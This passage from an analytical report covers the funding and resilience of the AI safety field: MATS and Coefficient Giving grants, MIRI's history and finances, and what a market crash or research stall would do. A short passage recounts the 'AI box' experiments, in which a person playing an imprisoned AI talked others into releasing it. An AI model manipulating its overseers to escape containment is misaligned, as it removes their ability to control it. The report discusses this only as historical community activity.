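Coefficient Giving funds much of this system. In 2025 it gave MATS $11.8 million in July and $3.6 million in September, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. It also gave $2.3 million to the ERA fellowships that year, and has given Kairos $50 million for two years. When Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, closed its own programme for university AI safety groups, it passed the work to Kairos, so the groups still depend largely on the same funder. A change in its priorities could therefore reduce recruitment at the student groups, the supervised research programme and the main fellowship at once.

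MATS has also had other supporters. In its 2024 report, it thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmakers, the Foresight Institute and several individual donors, among others. In March 2026 OpenAI gave it access to AI tools worth an estimated $120,000, far less than Coefficient Giving's grants. Coefficient's own funding is also becoming more varied. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes, though the same staff advise both Good Ventures and the other donors.

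Without these grants MATS could not continue in its present form. Stipends for 120 fellows cost $1.8 million for one summer, before housing, offices or staff. However, its mentors are volunteers, and Kidd says most fellows spend much less than their computing budget. A smaller version could drop the housing, run remotely and pay stipends only to fellows who needed them. Coefficient has also increased its support for SPAR, a programme designed to add participants cheaply.

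AI Safety Camp shows that a training programme can survive on little money. It started in 2018, which makes it the oldest programme in Thomas-Walters's audit, and it runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year without ever having had a grant from a major funder. Coefficient's two grants to MATS in 2025 would fund the camp for about fifty years at the top of that range. The camp is also the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that participants were already interested in AI safety and might have joined the field without the camp, so its survival is better evidence about cost than about results. Clay did find nine people who had moved directly between the camp and MATS.

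Even a cheap programme would need mentors, who are harder to replace than stipends. Mentors can volunteer because AI companies, non-profits and institutes pay their salaries. If those employers cut their safety staff, MATS could lose its mentors even while it still had money for fellows. Professors with permanent posts could supervise some fellows, as they do doctoral students, but only a fraction of the present number.

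## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an AI safety group that lived through years of neglect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity, worked on AI safety for more than a decade before there were frontier companies or large grants to pay for mentors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old who never went to college, founded it near Atlanta in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was first called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" meant the point at which machines become far more intelligent than people. The charity has had its current name since February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

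The founders originally meant to build such a machine. In a notice posted by the Foresight Institute (2001), Yudkowsky described plans for a "seed AI" that would understand and improve itself. Over the next few years he came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not automatically share human morality, and the institute devoted itself to the problem of making one "friendly". Few people cared about this work. GiveWell (2010), which recommends charities, thought the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and regretted that many people laughed them off.

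### Living from one year to the next

The institute began with volunteers and very little money. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it started a programming language in 2001, dropped it in 2003, and had no executive director until 2004. *SIAI* (2011), which draws on an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, reports that it had about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

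The institute then began to attract large donors. Over the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in gifts from other donors. In 2007 Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave $323,000 between them, most of the year's donations. The institute spent more than it received in 2008, and in 2009 it reported that a contractor had stolen $118,803, over a fifth of that year's budget. Later filings imply that it ended 2009 with about $170,000, enough to cover less than four months of spending.

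The figures for the next five years come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of its tax filings.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 | $440,000 | 8 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 | $430,000 | 5 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $752,000 | 7 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $1,778,000 | 30 |
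| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 | $2,186,000 | 28 |

The institute therefore never had enough savings to cover a year's spending in its first 12 years. It built a proper reserve in 2013 by cutting its spending almost in half. It also sold assets worth $698,000 in 2012 and 2013, which may have included its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

The institute had few paid staff. In 2010 it spent $201,200 on officers' pay and nothing on other salaries, enough for two or three people at the roughly $84,000 a year that Yudkowsky earned. By 2014 total pay had risen to $438,000, enough for six or seven people at the executive director's salary of $67,000. Four of the six directors took no pay that year, like the officers of Pugwash.

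### A community much larger than its payroll

Many more people took part than the institute could employ. From February 2000 they argued about superintelligent machines on a mailing list called SL4. In the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter sent to the list, the institute thanked recent donors and advertised a volunteer meeting. Yudkowsky later wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and in 2009 the institute founded LessWrong, a web forum that grew up around them. He also wrote a popular Harry Potter story about rationality that attracted mathematicians and computer scientists.

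Much of the writing on LessWrong was about reasoning rather than AI, which probably helped the community last. People could enjoy the forum without expecting intelligent machines soon, so it didn't depend on AI news to keep its readers.

The Singularity Summit brought people together in person every year from 2006 to 2012. Admission was free until 2008, but by 2010 the Summit made a surplus. Income from services, mostly from the Summit, made up between 17 and 30 per cent of the institute's total income in 2010 to 2012. Programmes for interns and visiting fellows let a few younger people work with the staff.

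Members also shared ideas and stories. In the "AI box" experiments, for example, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried to persuade another member to release it. By his own account, he won three of five games.

Most participants earned their living elsewhere, and some later became important to the field. In 2012 the institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, outlined a paper on AI risk with Carl Shulman, Nick Beckstead and Paul Christiano. Beckstead later helped run the FTX Future Fund, and Christiano became a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Jaan Tallinn, now a major funder of the field, defended the institute to a sceptical Holden Karnofsky in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011).

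The institute had several of the traits that Taylor found in the National Woman's Party. Its core members stayed for a long time. Yudkowsky still chaired the board in 2024, and Anna Salamon, who was giving talks for the institute in 2009, was still a director. They were also strongly committed. Commenting on *SIAI Fundraising*, an early draft of the outsider's analysis, Yudkowsky mentioned that he spent roughly what he earned and was not saving for retirement. The community also had a strong culture, but it was less exclusive than the party because anyone could join LessWrong.

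The comparison fails in one important respect because the party was the remnant of a mass movement, while the institute had never been large and its income grew during the years of neglect. The institute is good evidence that a small group can start and persist when hardly anyone cares, but weaker evidence that a large group can survive shrinking.

### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

The best-known criticism came in May 2012 from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell and later a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the institute's work was more likely to increase the danger from AI than to reduce it, though he expected it to do neither.

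Karnofsky objected to the plan of giving a superintelligent machine a carefully designed goal and then letting it act. He thought the chance of disaster was over 90 per cent even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design, because a mistake in the goal or in the machine's picture of the world could be fatal and nobody could test the design beforehand. He preferred what he called a "tool" to an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He also doubted that anyone could develop useful safety theory so far ahead of the technology, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

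His complaints about the organisation were just as serious. He mentioned the theft, the lack of impressive endorsements and the small number of publications. He wrote that the institute's staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational but had few achievements to prove it. Much of their work also had little to do with AI. Notes from an interview the year before, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), describe a proposal for a panel of experts to make sense of research on diet, and Yudkowsky's work turning the Sequences into two popular books.

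Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, accepted many of the complaints about the organisation. He explained that a research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of excellent mathematicians who cared about the problem, so the institute had first tried to build a community that could provide both. He cited Yudkowsky's argument that AI tools had hidden dangers. He added that AI agents would be more powerful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

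The institute was right about agents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points out that companies now sell AI agents that can carry out long programming tasks. But Karnofsky was right to doubt the early theory. AI companies train enormous networks on data and then try to find out what the networks have learned, rather than writing down a goal and proving that it is safe. However, he went too far in giving a probability of over 90 per cent that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant, since much of today's safety research is about the goals that AI systems acquire.

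The critique did the institute little financial harm. Karnofsky had advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money aside for other organisations, but contributions rose from $664,000 in 2011 to $1 million in 2012 and $1.3 million in 2013. His essay became the most upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. Open Philanthropy later became a major donor, giving the institute over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

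In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. He said that he could not run an organisation and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. When Muehlhauser took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The donors' patience gave a badly run group time to improve, though similar patience could also have kept a hopeless one going.

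### The price of independence

The institute was free to pursue ideas that a university or company might have rejected, but it remained isolated from mainstream AI research. Muehlhauser contrasted it with the Future of Humanity Institute, which published in academic journals and benefited from Oxford's reputation. He thought the two complemented each other, and admitted that his own institute had not tried very hard to get impressive endorsements. Still, a senior AI developer at Google had told a conference to listen to Yudkowsky, and the leading AI textbook discussed his work. Although it was less respected, the institute outlived the Future of Humanity Institute, partly because it had no host institution that could close it.

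From 2013 the institute concentrated on a narrow set of mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and handle uncertainty. This work had little direct connection to the large neural networks that came to dominate AI. In 2018 the institute decided to keep much of its research private by default, in case it helped people build dangerous systems. Unpublished work is easily lost when the people who did it leave. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a critic asked for a better account of past projects, and a staff member replied that secrecy was not the main reason for the lack of detailed lists.

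The institute also depended heavily on Yudkowsky. Others managed it, and the leadership changed several times, but he supplied most of its early ideas and attracted many of its supporters. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan found him original and funny but arrogant. An organisation so closely identified with one person can keep its purpose for decades, but it may struggle to win over people who dislike him.

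### From research to public alarm

Donors who had profited from cryptocurrency gave the institute large sums in 2017 and again in 2021, when total contributions reached $25.8 million. It ended 2021 with net assets of $29.6 million. Over the next three years it chose not to hold fundraisers and took in $5.3 million, little more than a quarter of the $18.7 million it spent. It could keep working because its reserves covered the difference.

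MIRI has lasted, but its original research programme has become a small part of its work. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was the institute's main work until about 2022, and it now tries to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published a bestseller arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, spending on research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million between 2024 and 2025, while spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million.

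MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These two gifts and the $12.4 million MIRI held at the end of 2025 would together cover about three years of spending at the $8 million it expected for 2026.

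About 350 people had given to the fundraiser, but their donations made up only 11 per cent of the combined $16.3 million. The rest came from Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute has had many small donors for years. Soares announced that 263 of them gave $632,000 in the summer of 2015. Such donors could have covered most of the institute's costs in 2014, but they could not do so today.

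### Could a professional field live like this?

In 2010 the institute cost about as much to run as the 2026 base salaries of two senior software engineers at Anthropic, before adjusting for inflation. Three or four enthusiasts could keep it open. Even at $100,000 each per year, including overheads, the field's 1,100 or more people would cost at least $110 million a year, and most of them cost more than that.

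The institute offered its early members little money or prestige, so it attracted people who cared a great deal about the problem. Many of today's researchers probably care just as much, but good salaries and interesting technical work also draw them to the field, and those could disappear. Today's research is also more expensive. Many experiments need access to advanced models and a lot of computing power, whereas Yudkowsky needed little more than a computer and time to write.

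Even the institute would find it hard to go back to living cheaply. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million, and Yudkowsky earned about $600,000. It would have to cut its spending by 85 per cent to return to its 2014 budget. Some staff might accept much lower pay for the cause, but others have families to support and rents they took on at their present salaries.

A core of the field could still survive on this scale of funding. If a tenth of its people, about 110, stayed on at $100,000 a year each, they would cost $11 million a year, slightly more than Moskovitz's gift to the institute. They would far outnumber the group that kept the subject going in 2010, and could continue with theory, policy and teaching. But they would have to give up most experiments on the newest models unless a company or government provided the computing power.

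## What different kinds of lull would do to the AI safety field

In December 2026, AI was still advancing very fast and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just reported runaway demand, but investors were losing confidence. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 11.6 per cent (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). AI shares recovered a little the following week, but the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026).

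AI shares dropped again on 4 December, wiping out Wall Street's gains for the week (Choe, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, 2026). Investors had learned that OpenAI's revenue had stayed at about $50 billion a year for two months, nearly 20 per cent below the company's target (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). Falls of this size have happened before without a lull. *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (Todd, 2024) lists drops of more than half in Nvidia's shares in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and the shares recovered each time.

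### A crash, a stall and a loss of interest

A lull could mean that share prices collapse while research continues, that research stalls for several years, or that the public loses interest while AI keeps advancing.

AI share prices could crash even if the technology did not disappoint. Todd pointed out that companies have bought AI chips expecting enormous software revenues, so investors might sell if those revenues merely failed to double in a year. Donors with AI shares would then have less to give. Todd expected funding to tighten less than it did after FTX collapsed, but that was before Anthropic's listing tied so much of the field's hoped-for income to one share price. If the crash came before Anthropic's founders could sell or give away their shares, charities would receive less from them.

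Safety researchers at AI companies could lose their jobs quickly in a crash. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explained that companies can cut spending on training and research at short notice, whereas data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. Data centre owners would have to rent out spare capacity cheaply, so the researchers who kept their jobs could afford more experiments. Some companies would also have time to adjust. Anthropic, for example, could probably pay its researchers for a good while with the money from its listing.

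A technical stall would be harder on the field, because it would probably also cause a crash. If models stopped improving, investors would stop paying and companies would cut research, making further improvement less likely. AI research has gone through two such periods, known as AI winters, each after researchers made promises they could not keep. They lasted from roughly 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

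If AI progress stalled, people who had warned that dangerous AI was close would look wrong. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong essay on the language models behind today's chatbots, predicts that many funders would move on, journalists would lose interest, and the clever young people now drawn to AI safety would avoid it. The essay's premise was slow progress in everything except coding, which looks wrong now that AI has advanced quickly in 2026. Its predictions could still be right if a stall came later.

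Public interest could also fade without a crash or stall, as it did for nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In AI, donors could be richer than ever and companies could still be hiring, but safety teams would have fewer outside defenders and government institutes would have trouble justifying their budgets. Fewer people would apply to training programmes because AI would be in the news less.

A stall would hurt the AI safety field most, but it would not be the most dangerous lull for everybody else. The field would lose a great deal of money and respect, but the world would have more time to prepare, which Todd calls a "saving grace". A loss of interest would leave the field with most of its money while the danger grew and politicians turned to other issues. After a crash, the risk would depend on whether companies cut their safety research faster than the work that makes models more capable.

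### Could money, jobs and attention all go at once?

The main reason to doubt the field's staying power is that its sources of support all depend on AI's continued success. Many donors hold AI shares or expect to, many safety researchers work for AI companies, and the public worries about AI because it keeps getting more impressive. If AI disappointed people, the field could lose donations, jobs and an audience within a year or two.

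Suppose each of the three has a one-in-five chance of collapsing over the next decade. The chance of losing all of them would be less than 1 per cent if they were independent, and 20 per cent if they always collapsed together. One collapse could also make the others more likely. Todd describes a spiral in which funding cuts damage morale, low morale leads to quarrels inside the community, and the quarrels attract hostile press coverage, which damages morale further.

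This argument doesn't apply to a loss of public interest, because AI shares could keep rising. It is much stronger for a crash or a stall, though even then some of the field's resources might survive.

Todd thought donors with other assets would offer limited protection, since an AI crash would probably come when other shares and cryptocurrencies were falling too, as they did together in 2022. In autumn 2026 the losses were more uneven. The S&P 500 fell only a quarter as far as Nvidia, even though it includes Nvidia, and on 4 December health care and most shares outside technology held up better than the rest. A foundation with a broad mix of investments would have lost some money but could have kept making grants. AI safety has few such donors, and the Packard Foundation's grants to the International Dialogues are small.

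Money already set aside would help for longer. Open Philanthropy used such money to give more in 2022 despite its losses. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, may find this harder to repeat now that it commits so much more each year. Several of its largest grantees have funding for two or three years, which would last into a lull but probably not until the end of it.

Government institutes depend on politicians rather than share prices, so they protect the field well against a market crash but poorly against a loss of interest. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* complained that the United States was demolishing its AI Safety Institute and that Britain had renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Both changes came during a boom.

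A crash could even bring the field new people. One reply to the LessWrong question *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggested that many AI researchers who lost their jobs could move into safety work. Non-profits now struggle to match company salaries, and that gap would narrow. But somebody would have to pay these researchers just as donations were falling. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* also warns that, with cheap computing and no pressure to release products, some of them might instead try out new designs and find one that makes AI more capable for the same cost.

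So donations, jobs and attention would probably all fall together in a long stall. In a crash without a long stall, donations would fall most, jobs would depend on which companies had cash, and attention would depend on how useful people still found the products.

### How long the reserves would last

An organisation's runway is how long it can pay its costs from reserves and remaining income. Suppose a non-profit's income just covers its costs, one donor provides 70 per cent of that income, and the non-profit has a year's costs in reserve. If the donor leaves, reserves must cover 70 per cent of costs, so they last 12 ÷ 0.7, or about 17 months. If the donor halves its gift, reserves must cover 35 per cent and last about 34 months.

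| What happens | Gap, as a share of the original costs | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Main donor halves its gift | 35% | 34 months |
| Main donor leaves | 70% | 17 months |
| Main donor leaves and the others halve their gifts | 85% | 14 months |
| Main donor leaves and the organisation cuts costs by 30% at once | 40% | 30 months |
| Main donor leaves and the organisation cuts costs by half at once | 20% | 60 months |

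Delaying cuts can halve how long an organisation survives. One that halves its costs on the day its donor leaves can last five years. If it waits a year, it uses up savings worth 8.4 of the 12 months of costs it had in reserve, and the remaining 3.6 last another 18 months, for a total of 30 months instead of 60. Directors want to keep a good team together while they look for a new donor, and in a short downturn they would be right to. In a lull as long as the AI winters, which lasted about six years each, the delay could close the organisation.

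The example is optimistic, because redundancy payments and office leases make it impossible to halve costs in a day. The 17 months also depends on the reserve being in cash or something equally safe. If it were in AI shares and they halved in value, it would last less than nine months. Some groups also have less than a year's costs in the bank, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did in its early years.

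### Does a wider range of income help?

In a 2019 meta-analysis, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined earlier studies to test the common advice that non-profits should raise money from as many kinds of source as possible. *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, their article in Nonprofit Quarterly, reports that varied income sometimes improved an organisation's finances, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. The studies measured different things, from growth to survival, which may explain some of the disagreement.

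An extra source of income can help an organisation less than expected. A government grant may not cover the full cost of the work it pays for. The organisation also needs staff who know how to deal with each new kind of funder, and existing donors may give less if they think it has plenty of other support. For a ten-person research group, a second large funder could mean hiring an administrator instead of a researcher.

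The state of the economy may explain part of the mixed record. Choi, in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed American non-profits from 2004 to 2012. Those with more varied sources of income had steadier income in normal years, but the benefit shrank in the recession that began in 2007, when many sources fell at once. The kind of income mattered more. Government grants and fees for services held up fairly well, while investment income made matters worse.

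Choi's measure counts a sudden rise in income as instability and does not directly show which organisations closed. The pattern is still relevant to AI safety because gifts from people who own AI shares behave much like investment income, even if the recipient records them as donations.

*Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* examines a better rule than splitting income evenly, which is to choose sources that tend not to fall at the same time. For an AI safety group, this might mean a government contract, or a foundation whose money is in property or health care. But the rule can fail in some kinds of work. *Revenue composition and financial health*, a study of 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian non-profits between 2003 and 2020, found that varied income harmed their finances.

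Research suggests that most non-profits that grow large do so without diversifying their funding. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) found that of the more than 200,000 non-profits opened in the United States since 1970, only 144 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most of the 144 got the bulk of their money from a single type of funder. Bridgespan, a firm that advises non-profits, repeated the exercise in 2024 for the Stanford Social Innovation Review and found 297 organisations founded since 1990 that had passed the same mark. Of these, 269 got at least 60 per cent of their revenue from one category, such as government or fees.

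This is weaker support for relying on Coefficient Giving than it first appears, because the finding is about types of funder rather than single donors. An organisation that depends on government money may have contracts with a dozen states. Bridgespan also studied only organisations that had grown large, so its figures can't show how many others relied on one type of funder and failed. Large gifts from foundations and individuals were the main income for just 33 of the 297, and Bridgespan warned that such organisations may be financially vulnerable without multi-year commitments. Most AI safety non-profits are funded this way.

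The two lines of research are compatible. Specialising in one kind of funder helps an organisation grow during a boom, while having funders whose finances don't rise and fall together helps it get through a slump. AI safety groups have specialised very successfully but have hardly begun to diversify their funding.

### Is it worth preparing?

Todd thought AI safety groups should have a plan for losing funding, and that advocates should be careful about hyping what AI will do in the next year or two. If their case seems to depend on such claims, a crash will make them look as if they fell for a bubble. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* goes further and recommends that the field point to harm AI already causes and work more closely with researchers on bias and other present-day problems.

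A crash may embarrass the field less than expected. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicted that people would keep using AI even if many AI companies failed, and would treat whichever product was most popular as the winner. People kept using the internet after dot-com shares collapsed in 2000. Someone who relies on a capable AI system at work every day is unlikely to decide that AI is harmless because share prices fell. This argument is convincing for a crash but much weaker for a stall, when the predictions themselves would have failed. Todd's advice takes little enough effort to be worth following in either case.

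*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* treats a crash as an opportunity. Companies short of money would be distracted and have less political influence, and journalists would become hostile to them. Campaigners could then win restrictions that a booming industry would block, and could do so before AI became capable enough to make control much harder. The writer doubts that AI safety people could lead such a campaign, because many of them work closely with companies and governments and have little experience building alliances with other civic groups.

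Recent events give the idea some support. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Bomey reported, voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centres, which people can oppose without believing in superintelligence. But the largest companies would survive a crash and could buy those that failed. Todd expected new policy to become harder to pass for some years, because the issue would seem less urgent. The chief executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 also came before the sell-off began, when the public was frightened by how fast AI was moving. A crash would probably help campaigns over electricity, jobs or privacy much more than campaigns for rules on AI systems that most people no longer expected to be built.

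Others think there may be no time for a lull. In the discussion under Todd's post, Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, wrote that billions left in the bank when that happens "will be useless". On this view, reserves and permanent professorships are both a waste. An organisation with steady income has to save a quarter of it for three years to build up a year's reserve, so it does a quarter less work in what may be the years that matter most.

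The field as a whole would lose less by saving for a lull, because Coefficient says that staff time limits its work more than money does, and little is lost by saving money it cannot spend well this year. A commenter called Ebenezer Dukakis argued that the greatest pessimists have the most reason to prepare for a slowdown. Such a person might put the chance of very powerful AI within five years at 80 per cent, and humanity's chance of survival at 5 per cent if it arrives by then and 50 per cent if a lull comes instead. Fast progress then contributes 4 percentage points to the total chance of survival and a lull contributes 10, so most of the hope lies in the outcome this person thinks less likely. It would therefore be odd for a pessimist to ignore a lull, though how best to spend the next dollar still depends on where it would change the chance of survival most.

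The same disagreement affects which investments donors should hold. Colbourn wanted them to sell their AI shares, because people who profit from AI companies may be reluctant to oppose them. Todd shared the worry but thought selling could leave donors with far less money just when AI was most dangerous. If AI companies grew from 5 per cent of the stock market to half of it, their shares would have done ten times as well as the market. Dukakis instead suggested investing in assets that rise when AI shares fall.

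Both bets are reasonable, and they protect against different outcomes. Holding AI shares gives the field the most money if AI advances quickly and the least in a lull. As long as most of its donors hold them, whether by choice or because they work for an AI company, the field will need other funders during a lull.
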